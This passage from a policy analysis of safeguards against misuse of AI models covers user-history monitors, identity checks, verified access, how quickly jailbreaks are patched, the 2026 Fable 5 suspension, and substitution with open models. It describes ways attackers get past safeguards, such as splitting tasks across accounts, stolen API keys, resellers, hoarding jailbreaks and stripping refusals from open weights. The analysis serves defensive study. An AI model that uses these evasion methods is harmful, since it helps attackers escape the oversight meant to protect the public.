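| The same trained classifier | The user's most suspicious requests | Not given | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general model | One request | Not given | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | The user's most suspicious requests | Not given | 0.86 |

Reading a user's history helped the larger model much more than the small one, probably because the larger model was better at seeing how separate questions fit together. The monitor kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old they were. A simpler version read only the latest requests, fewer than 100, so the attacker could defeat it by asking enough harmless questions to push the harmful ones out of the requests it read. The extra questions also made the better monitor flag many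 more harmless users.

A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 isn't accurate enough to justify automatic bans. If the scores of attackers and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width, it has to flag about a quarter of harmless users to catch 80% of attackers. If ten of 10,000 people asking about biology were attackers, it would flag eight of them and about 2,500 harmless users. A provider could use the monitor to choose whom to examine more closely, but a person or another system would still have to identify the attackers among those flagged.

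In practice, the monitor might do better or worse than it did in the test. The harmless users in the test asked about subjects related to biological weapons, which made them unusually hard to tell apart from attackers. Most real users never ask about these subjects. But Brown and colleagues also assumed that the provider could trace every request to one user. An attacker who spreads twelve questions over twelve unconnected accounts leaves only one innocent question in each history. This kind of monitoring therefore depends on the provider's ability to link accounts, and it gives attackers who split their tasks another reason to buy more accounts.

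### Identity checks

Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive and accounts that belong to the same person easier to link. Anthropic can ask users to prove who they are when there are signs that they are reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and those who fail lose their accounts.

Attackers have several ways around identity checks. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that used automated tools to pass them at financial exchanges and online marketplaces. The group also ran fake verification pages that relayed victims' details to the real service, then took over each session once the victim had passed the check. These methods could presumably work against an AI company too.

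Attackers can avoid the identity check by using stolen API keys. An API key is a password that lets a program use the model, and the provider bills the key's owner for that use. An attacker with a stolen key therefore looks like a customer the provider has already accepted. One French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, mixing the attack traffic with the owners' normal use. The activist pursued 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one company's stolen key for about three weeks. An owner who watches their bill might notice such a theft before the provider does.

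Buying from a reseller is easier still. The orthopoxvirus application came from an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. When many people share an account, the provider can't tell which requests belong together. Resellers can also cheat their customers. Anthropic found one that advertised cheap access to Claude but passed the requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details.

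### Verified access

A provider can also offer a dangerous ability only to people it has checked. One way is to give everyone the same model but block fewer requests from approved users. Other users can still get the ability with a good enough jailbreak. Offering the most capable model only to approved users protects better against jailbreaks, because someone who jailbreaks the public service can get no more than the public model can do.

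If the provider restricts the whole model to approved users, S becomes the cost of stealing an approved user's credentials or deceiving the people who approve users. An attacker who gets in may meet fewer safeguards, so q could be close to 1. But the provider has far fewer users to watch and knows what each is supposed to be working on, so unusual requests should be easier to notice.

There is some evidence that withholding a model from the public helps protect it. Anthropic had seen no attempts by Chinese companies to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public, although they copied its public models on a huge scale. The Russian-speaking group also tried to reach an unreleased Claude model. It stole keys from a company that supplies AI services, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed, according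 to Anthropic. But this was one group over a short period, and a successful thief might have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic now considers verified access the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities. It argues that a classifier can't tell a drug researcher from a weapons researcher when both ask the same technical questions, so the provider needs to know who is asking. The venom and toxin cases support the claim about classifiers. They give less support to the claim about identity, because knowing who someone is doesn't reveal what they or their employer will do with the answers. Several of the scientists in Anthropic's cases worked on state-backed programmes or at credible institutions, and might have passed a check if they had lived elsewhere. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or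 defensive science.

Such checks also favour people with recognised employers. A scientist at a well-known university can easily show why they need help with virology, but an independent researcher, a student or a small company in a poor country may find it much harder, even if their work is equally legitimate.

### Misuse that nobody has counted

Threat reports cover only the misuse that a provider has found and chosen to publish. Anthropic, for example, says it selected the most notable and novel cases. These reports show that monitoring sometimes works, but not what share of misuse it catches. Bengio and colleagues likewise found little systematic data on how common or serious AI-enabled fraud and similar crimes are.

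Some of Anthropic's cases suggest that routine monitoring misses a lot. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. When it searched 30 days of activity connected with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served harmful purposes.

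Providers could estimate how much misuse they miss by planting test cases. Suppose a team secretly runs 100 realistic misuse projects and the monitors catch 30 of them. If the monitors also catch 12 real projects over the same period, a rough estimate of the total number of real projects is 12 ÷ 0.3, or 40. Real attackers may be better or worse at hiding than the testers, but this estimate would still be more informative than a list of the projects caught.

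### The cost to privacy

The records used to find attackers also contain everyone else's conversations, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal problems and unpublished work. If a monitor flags 2,500 harmless users along with eight attackers, staff or other AI models may read a lot of private material.

Anthropic's investigation of the Chinese AI companies shows how much a provider can see. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Through these requests, it could see one company's internal plans, working passwords for a Russian government database, and footage from hundreds of cameras that someone was using to follow one person in China. Most of these customers didn't know that their requests had reached Anthropic or that its investigators might look at them.

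Some businesses handle confidential material, so they choose services that store nothing. The chikungunya platform used the same kind of service to hide what its customers were doing. Anthropic now argues that providers need to keep some data to offer advanced biology safely. A provider could limit the intrusion by keeping records only for its most capable models or for sensitive subjects, but an attacker who splits a task could send the harmless-looking parts through a service that keeps no record.

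## Whether fast patching changes the balance

When a provider patches a jailbreak, it stops working for every user of the service at once, whereas banning a user leaves it working for others. How much patching protects a closed model depends on how long a jailbreak works before the provider patches it and how soon attackers find another.

### The life of a jailbreak

A jailbreak begins when someone finds an input that gets past the safeguards. The finder and perhaps a few others may use it for a while without the provider knowing. This private use ends when the finder reports the method or posts it online, or when the provider notices it in its records. The provider then patches the weakness, often by retraining a classifier on examples of the attack. Attackers change the method until it gets past the new classifier, and the cycle starts again.

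A classifier is easier to patch than the model it guards. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A provider can retrain a small separate classifier much more often.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an ambitious developer might run this cycle. In the example, a hypothetical company retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on new jailbreaks. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys others on black markets if they sell for less than an amateur working alone might spend. Each purchase gives the company an example to train on, though a reliable buyer might also encourage people to look for more jailbreaks.

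The company also prepares for its safeguards to fail. It assumes that it might need a month to notice and correct a problem, a figure that Clymer and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It therefore keeps the model available only if the risk would stay acceptable for a month after the safeguards suddenly stopped working. In an extreme case, it restricts access to the model.

### How often an attacker has a working jailbreak

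Suppose working jailbreaks reach an attacker at random moments, at an average rate λ, and each lasts for an average time D from the moment the attacker gets it until it stops working. Then

chance of having at least one at a random moment = 1 − e^(−λD)

If every jailbreak lasts exactly D days, the attacker has no working jailbreak only if none arrived in the last D days. When jailbreaks arrive at random, at an average of λ per day, the chance of that is e^(−λD). The formula still holds if lifetimes vary, as long as they average D days.

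Deadlines for fixing ordinary software flaws suggest two values of D to try. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* normally gives a program's maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before the company makes it public. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the target is seven days. These periods show what a slow and a fast response might look like, though they are not evidence of how long jailbreaks last.

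| A new jailbreak arrives on average | Lasts 1 day | Lasts 7 days | Lasts 30 days | Lasts 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 13% | 63% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Every 30 days | 3% | 21% | 63% | 95% |
| Every 180 days | 0.6% | 4% | 15% | 39% |

An attacker who gets one jailbreak a month has a working jailbreak 95% of the time if each lasts 90 days, but only 21% of the time if each lasts a week. A specialist who finds one every week has a working one 63% of the time even if each is patched after seven days. To bring that below 21%, the provider would have to patch each one in less than two days.

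For someone with a stripped copy of an open model, D has no limit and the chance is always 100%.

Fast patching mostly delays a patient attacker. Someone who gets an average of one jailbreak a month is almost certain to get at least one within a year, however quickly the provider fixes each one. A project that needs 30 days of help in total takes about 144 days if the attacker has access 21% of the time, and about 32 days if the attacker has access 95% of the time. That delay of nearly four months could matter a great deal in a weapons project, because it gives investigators more time. Delay matters much less to someone who can finish a break-in in one afternoon with a single jailbreak.

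Patching also affects cost, because D limits the number of projects N that a bypass can serve. In the earlier invented example, a bypass cost $18,000 to find and served two projects, each with running costs of $1,000. If the attacker starts a project every three and a half days, a bypass must last seven days to serve two projects. A 90-day life would allow about 26 projects and reduce the cost per project from $10,000 to about $1,700.

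D includes the time an attacker uses a jailbreak before the provider notices, which may be much longer than the repair takes. Suppose the provider takes six weeks to notice each jailbreak and seven more days to repair it. With one new jailbreak a month, the attacker has a working one 80% of the time. Cutting the repair to one day lowers this only to 76%. Keeping the seven-day repair but noticing each jailbreak after one week lowers it to 37%. A provider that already repairs weaknesses within days will usually gain more from better monitoring than from faster retraining.

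### Hoarding and shared weaknesses

The formula assumes that a jailbreak's lifetime starts when the attacker gets it. But if the provider learns about jailbreaks mainly by seeing people use them, an attacker can save one until it's needed. If each jailbreak lasts a week after its first use, someone who collects one a month for six months can then use them one after another for six weeks of continuous access, although the formula puts the chance of having a working jailbreak on any given day at 21%.

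An attacker who hoards jailbreaks risks losing them, because someone else may find and report the same method, or a new model or retrained classifier may block it by accident. Bounties and red-teaming therefore help, since any weakness they uncover may be one that an attacker was saving. If they uncover three of the six saved methods, the attacker has three weeks of access instead of six.

The formula also assumes that jailbreaks appear and stop working independently of one another, but many share a mechanism. A patch that blocks the mechanism can make a whole collection useless in one day. It also lowers λ, because variants that the attacker would have found later no longer work. Blocking only the exact wording of one prompt does almost nothing. If the attacker in the $18,000 example needs only $100 worth of time to reword the prompt after such a patch, the cost per project falls towards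 $1,050 over many projects, even though the provider patches every week.

### Patching from a few examples

Researchers can measure how much a patch blocks beyond the attack that prompted it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave their defences one successful example of each of six known jailbreaking strategies. They used a language model to write about 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. They then trained an input classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests, and placed it in front of three models, including GPT-4o.

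This classifier cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants it hadn't seen by a factor of more than 15. If a variant had worked half the time before the patch, it would work about 3% of the time afterwards, and an attacker would need about 20 independent tries for an even chance of success. The imitations lowered the average success rate across all the attacks from 12% to about 1.3%.

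The team also tried a simpler defence that filtered requests by matching text patterns. It worked well against the same strategies but much less well against the variants, as expected of a patch that depends on wording.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work against real attackers. Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody searched the new classifier for weak points. They warn that attackers who knew about the method might design jailbreaks around it. The classifier refused few extra harmless requests, but the harmless requests used to train and test it came from the same collection of chats, which favours it. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, so the experiment leaves out the period of private use.

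Peng and colleagues say that fast patching suits misuse in which each failure does little harm, because the provider can learn from the first failures before the damage grows. Fast patching is a poor defence when one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

Piet and colleagues studied how quickly a classifier becomes outdated. They put together 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own judgments, without new human labels, cut the share it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with one in 1,000 harmless requests blocked.

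Public jailbreaks seem to have changed slowly enough in 2023 for weekly updates to keep up. But the jailbreaks in this collection came from websites where people shared them, and the researchers assumed that attackers did not adapt to the classifier. A secret method designed to beat a particular classifier would be harder to catch. Retraining the classifier on its own judgments can make this worse, because if it labels a new kind of attack as harmless, retraining reinforces the error.

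The team built a second detector for unfamiliar attacks. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attaches the jailbreak to several questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. The detector caught some attacks that the retrained classifier had missed, but it also flagged 1% of harmless requests, or 100,000 a day on a service that receives ten million a day. The researchers suggest using it to find possible new threats for human analysts to review, not to retrain classifiers automatically.

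Evidence from current models suggests that some companies' patches are much broader than others'. In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues mostly adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts. They didn't publish a comparison with the original prompts, so their results don't show whether providers had done this. The adapted versions worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is better evidence that the techniques behind the public jailbreaks still work on those models. They failed on GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which suggests that a provider can block far more than exact wording. However, the UK institute's specialists kept finding new jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had responded to the earlier ones.

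### The suspension of Fable 5

The best-documented case of a company withdrawing and repairing a closed model was in June 2026. It involved Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to approved organisations for defensive security work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
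|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials that his researchers have found a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
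| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a retrained classifier |

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings on software flaws, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes her description of the experiment. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Anthropic says the model identified a number of flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

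According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Amazon's main concern was this demonstration code, called a proof of concept. Defenders use such code to check that a flaw is real and that a fix works, but an attacker can use it as the start of a break-in.

RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, describes reports that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that the White House worried about China getting the model. A complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would give the user something close to Mythos 5, because the two products share one model. The dispute was about whether Amazon had found a complete bypass or a small gap.

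Much of the government's side comes from unnamed officials. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* collects several news reports. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the government spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to do so and hadn't previously been told of a national security threat.

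Semafor reported that the government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same jailbreak, though the basis for this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic answered that officials had never raised Chinese access with the company and that it blocks use from inside China. The block gives only weak reassurance, because Anthropic's own threat reports describe many people getting around its location rules.

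Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, says that government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said from the start that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable. It argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general rule, stop almost every new release in the industry.

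Many security professionals took Anthropic's side. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Moussouris found the bypass easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. She and dozens of others signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Senator Warner questioned the administration's motive, telling CyberScoop that it had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic".

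Amazon had mixed interests too. The AI Central newsletter article *Investor and Informant* notes that Amazon is Anthropic's largest financial backer and main cloud provider, but also sells competing models, which the order did not affect. ITPro reports that Amazon first told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with officials about leading models in general. None of these interests affects whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

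### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model tested could write the same demonstration code, including Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker Claude model. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get, and suspending Fable 5 didn't reduce what they could do. The jailbreak would then rank at the bottom of Anthropic's severity scale.

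This evidence is limited because Anthropic ran the comparison itself while trying to get its product back on the market, and because the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were either already known or planted. Testing on flaws that weak models can find doesn't show how well the strongest model would do on harder ones. The government needed to know whether the same technique could get Fable 5 to find serious flaws that no other model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but it hasn't published a test on harder code that would show whether this is true.

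### What the repair achieved

With the government's involvement, Anthropic retrained a classifier to recognise the technique. Anthropic says the new version blocks it in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware reports that the US testing centre CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. No outside tester has published results that check the 99% figure.

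Even if accurate, the figure covers only one technique. Anthropic gives no rate for variants, and the patch in Peng and colleagues' experiment was much less effective against variants. An attacker could also retry. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, though the company could notice the 99 or so blocked requests. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after its return but did not specifically target this technique.

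The repair also blocked more of the harmless coding and debugging that Anthropic wants to allow. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a classifier that blocks attackers posing as programmers will also block real programmers. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news article from July 2026, reports users' complaints that the model was more restricted for coding than at its first release. Moussouris, writing after the model's return, called such guardrails "trigger-happy" and argued that they hold back defenders while attackers carry on.

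Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same flaws. Someone repeating Amazon's experiment might therefore get much the same help as before. The patch would make a real difference if attackers used the technique to look for harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Otherwise, it mainly restored the government's confidence while causing programmers some inconvenience.

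The case is a poor guide to how fast Anthropic can patch, because Fable 5's 19 days offline included negotiations with the government, and Anthropic hasn't said when the classifier was ready. The company now promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. To help it find jailbreaks, it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so if an attacker used a jailbreak once, two months before anyone reported it, there may be no data left to show it.

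### Recalling a service and recalling weights

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 in the afternoon and disabled both models for all customers that day. Nobody outside the company could use either model until Anthropic turned them back on. When Fable 5 returned, every user got the new classifier, whether or not they wanted it. A recall shortens D in the formula for every jailbreak of the model at once, even those the provider doesn't know about. A jailbreak that someone has kept secret is useless while the service is off, and the repair may have blocked it by the time the service returns.

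If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download copies that neither the order nor the new classifier could affect. They also wouldn't have needed Amazon's jailbreak, because they could have removed the refusals and used something close to Mythos 5.

A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is benefits from being able to recall it, even if no recall ever happens. Tests before release can miss an ability or a weakness, and the developer of a closed model can correct the mistake later. The correction is incomplete, because a recall, like a ban, leaves attackers with whatever they have already obtained and doesn't affect stolen copies of the weights.

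A staged release, like Z.AI's for GLM-5.3, also limits the damage from an early mistake. Jailbreaks found while few people have access are useful to fewer people, and the developer can fix them before the public gets access. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in late June, after the US government asked it to delay the wider release. OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to making such government access a permanent rule.

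Recall has drawbacks that open weights avoid. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access as well. Organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their own systems lost it for at least two weeks over a jailbreak of a different product. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, these organisations lost a useful tool without any gain in safety. Better identity checks would have allowed a narrower suspension but reduced users' privacy.

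Companies that depend on a model also risk having its provider or a government withdraw it without notice. AI Central reports that within 24 hours of the ban, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI, announced GLM-5.2, an open model with no restrictions on where people could use it. The company presented the suspension as proof that foreign customers can't rely on American models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.7-Code the same day, also with open weights. While Fable 5 was offline, anyone with enough hardware could download and keep a model from the same family that Anthropic says reproduced everything in Amazon's report.

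## When attackers can switch to another model

If Fable 5's classifiers keep blocking an attacker, the attacker can switch to Grok, Gemini or a downloaded copy of Kimi. The effort needed to jailbreak one model therefore determines how hard a misuse project is only if no model that is easier to misuse can do the work.

### The cheapest model that is good enough

Suppose a project requires a level of ability R, and a model without safeguards would have ability A at that kind of work. The model is good enough if the share of its usefulness that an attacker retains, q, still leaves at least R. An attacker who knows the prices then pays

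cost of the project = the lowest S/N + u among all models with q × A ≥ R

The table reuses the invented prices from the first cost table: $10,000 a project for a well-guarded closed model, $55 for a poorly guarded one and $10 for an open model stripped of its safeguards.

| Models good enough for the project | What the attacker does | Cost per project | Cost if the developer of the well-guarded model published its weights |
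|---|---|---|---|
| Only the well-guarded closed model | Jailbreaks it | $10,000 | $10 |
| A poorly guarded closed model as well | Jailbreaks the poorly guarded model | $55 | $10 |
| An open model as well | Strips the open model | $10 | $10 |

An attacker who values the project at $1,000 gives up if only the well-guarded model can do the job, but goes ahead if either of the other models can. In the second case, keeping the best model's weights private hasn't stopped the attack. The developer of the well-guarded model can't easily tell the two cases apart, because in both cases its classifiers block a user and the user leaves.

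Substitutes therefore weaken the case for keeping a model closed, but the effect is less permanent when the substitute is a poorly guarded closed model than when it is an open one. The closed model's provider can improve its classifiers, ban accounts or withdraw the model, which raises the attacker's cost back to $10,000. Nobody can take these steps with an open model that people have already downloaded.

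FAR.AI found price differences of more than a hundredfold between closed models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it argues that overall security depends heavily on the weakest models attackers can reach. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that every leading model should withstand, based on defences that some developers already use. Governments could require the models they buy to meet this standard. If weaker providers met it, the stronger providers' safeguards would prevent more harm, at least for tasks that no open model can do.

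Real attackers don't always find the model that is easiest to misuse. FAR.AI describes how an attacker who is refused may try several models and find a weak one, but may also settle for something less harmful or attract attention before that happens. Some of the people in Anthropic's threat reports also seem to have preferred Claude to any substitute. For example, the operator of the platform behind the chikungunya research returned to Claude after being banned, although running an open model would have avoided the risk of another ban. Perhaps the open models weren't good enough, or buying new accounts was easier than renting servers.

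An attacker can also use different models for different steps of a project. Suppose an open model can handle eight of the ten steps, and the other two need the well-guarded model. If a $200 one-off jailbreak is enough for each of those two, the project costs a little over $400 instead of $10,000. A closed model protects best when the attacker needs its extra ability at every step, or when the steps that need it are also the hardest to get past the classifiers.

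### When an older closed model will do

An attacker whose request is refused by a company's newest model may be able to switch to its previous one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares models on the harder version of Cybench, a set of practice puzzles that involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% and solved 9.4%, so it apparently solved every puzzle it agreed to try. But GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, solved 94.1%, at $1.16 per success. Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, solved 79.5% and 65.8%.

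Fable 5's refusals would not have hindered someone who needed only this kind of help. But the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would help with a real attack. The puzzles are a normal part of security training, so OpenAI may have been willing to allow them. British government testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards. OpenAI could also retire GPT-5.5 or tighten its safeguards.

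### GLM-5.2 as a substitute

The best-studied open substitute is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI. The company gave it to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Its MIT licence lets people use and alter the model with very few conditions.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest.

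His point holds for any task within GLM-5.2's ability, because a slightly weaker model that never refuses is more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that usually refuses. An attacker wouldn't have to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards first, so S would be close to zero. Opus 4.7's refusals also make the comparison of ability less certain, because they left SaferAI without a complete hacking result to compare with GLM-5.2's.

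In a July 2026 assessment, US government testers at CAISI found some safeguards in GLM-5.2. They reported that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models they compared it with, but that it might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. SaferAI probably chose questions that GLM-5.2 hadn't been trained to refuse. The disagreement matters little to people who host the model themselves, since CAISI notes that they can get around its safeguards.

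How good a substitute GLM-5.2 is depends on the task. The security company Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw that lets users of a website open other people's records. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI company Z.ai targets Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* gives GLM-5.2's score as 39%, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% for the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 runs cost about $0.17 per flaw found. The test covered only one kind of flaw, so it is weak evidence for the article's broader claim that GLM-5.2 matches Anthropic's Mythos-class model at finding software vulnerabilities.

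GLM-5.2 had much more trouble with longer attacks. Irregular, a security company, tested a copy that it ran itself and reported the results in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model solved three limited tasks that required several steps and a change of approach after the first one failed, but it completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. CAISI put GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6 and well below that of the strongest closed models.

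Attackers who want to find simple flaws in websites can already use an open model instead of a closed one. So can anyone who wants to repeat what Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, since Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Attackers who want a model to carry out a whole network intrusion may still need one of the strongest closed models. Fraud probably requires a less capable model than either task, because much of it consists of writing convincing messages.

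Running GLM-5.2 is affordable for an organised group. Z.AI charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with about $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. A project using ten million input tokens and two million output tokens would cost about $23 with GLM-5.2 and $100 with Opus 4.8. But Z.AI can log requests and close accounts, so someone who wants privacy has to host the model themselves. Willison gives its size as 753 billion parameters and 1.51 terabytes. It would need three of the eight-processor servers described earlier, which would cost about $1,700 a day at the same assumed rent. Compressing the model from about 16 bits per parameter to four would shrink it to about 380 gigabytes. It would then fit on one server for under $600 a day, probably with some loss of quality.

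### How long the strongest closed models stay ahead

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on an index of general ability that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If a new closed model makes a new kind of attack possible, an open model may therefore do the same about half a year later, and attackers could then switch to it to avoid the closed model's safeguards.

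These are averages across many tasks, so an open model may match a closed one at a particular task much earlier or later. Extra training can also close a gap quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and that the new model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 two months after publishing GLM-5.2's weights. Others with enough data and computing power could also have trained those weights further.

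Closed models still offer some protection after an open model catches up with one of them, because by then closed developers have usually released something better. At any moment, some abilities exist only in closed models, and keeping the weights closed helps prevent misuse of those abilities.

Half a year helps if defenders can use it to prepare. Even if an open model caught up in four months, a company with early access to a model that finds software flaws could report the flaws, wait the usual 90 days for repairs, and have a month left. Many users would be slow to install the repairs, but some would be safer than if attackers had got the model on the first day. Half a year is less useful against a biological threat, since developing and distributing a vaccine may take longer.

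The lag also depends on what developers decide to release. If the company with the strongest model released its weights, the lag would disappear immediately. The company couldn't defend that release by pointing to open substitutes, because no comparable open model would exist yet.

Developers of less advanced models do use this defence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its lowest rating for hacking risk to models that do not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". The highest rating requires a decisive contribution to serious harm that neither a released open model nor a leading model "without robust mitigations" could have made. The developer found Beam in line with comparable open models on hacking.

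Comparing a new model with those already available is a sensible way to estimate the risk one release adds, but it can miss the risk that builds up over several. If a developer treats any model within five percentage points of the best open one as comparable, four releases in a row can raise the success rate on some dangerous task from 20% to 40% without any of them counting as a material change. Because the comparison includes leading models without robust safeguards, one company's carelessness can also lower the risk rating of another company's model.

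### The letters of June and July 2026

Three days after Anthropic disabled Fable 5, more than 100 security professionals published an open letter opposing the suspension. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *When the Government Calls a Security Tool a Threat*, which draws on press reports, they argued that defenders use models like Fable 5 to find flaws before attackers do. In their view, taking the model away leaves the flaws in place while attackers keep using open models, especially Chinese ones that American export controls don't cover.

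But if the open models were good enough for attackers, defenders could have downloaded them too, and losing Fable 5 would have hurt neither side much. If Fable 5 was much better, attackers who could jailbreak it also lost a valuable tool. The signatories therefore need to explain why the suspension hurt mainly defenders. One possible reason is that some companies may forbid their staff to use Chinese models, while criminals can ignore such rules. A stronger reason is that Fable 5's safeguards blocked most attackers while allowing a good deal of defensive work. This explanation assumes the safeguards worked, so people who think closed safeguards add little protection can't use it.

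The July letter was about open models in general. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies signed it, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. They accepted that open weights bring "real and distinct risks" but asked policymakers not to prohibit them. They argued that open models let more people find and repair flaws, and that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. Some signatories would gain from wider use of open models, such as NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run them. But OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed models, also signed, according to Astral Codex Ten.

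The companies' argument is strongest for abilities that open models already have. A ban on new releases wouldn't remove the old copies from criminals' computers, and it would stop defenders from getting better ones. The argument is much weaker for an ability that only a guarded closed model has. Publishing that model would give it to attackers as well as defenders, who could have used it through verified access.

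Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days. Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with open ones, hadn't signed. According to CBS News, Amodei thought open weights were at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. Researchers need weights to study how tampering works, but what they learn can protect only future releases.

Anthropic said it supported open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called this ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A rule that allowed only harmless open models might soon exclude all the best ones.

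Alexander would not campaign for a ban on open weights before the first serious incident. He thinks doing so would use up political goodwill and fail, and he expects governments to restrict open weights soon after such an incident. He argues that hacking would cause billions of dollars in damage, but that governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. He also expects a smaller biological attack to come before a catastrophic one, since most bioterrorists have killed nobody and AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a large attack might come without a small one first.

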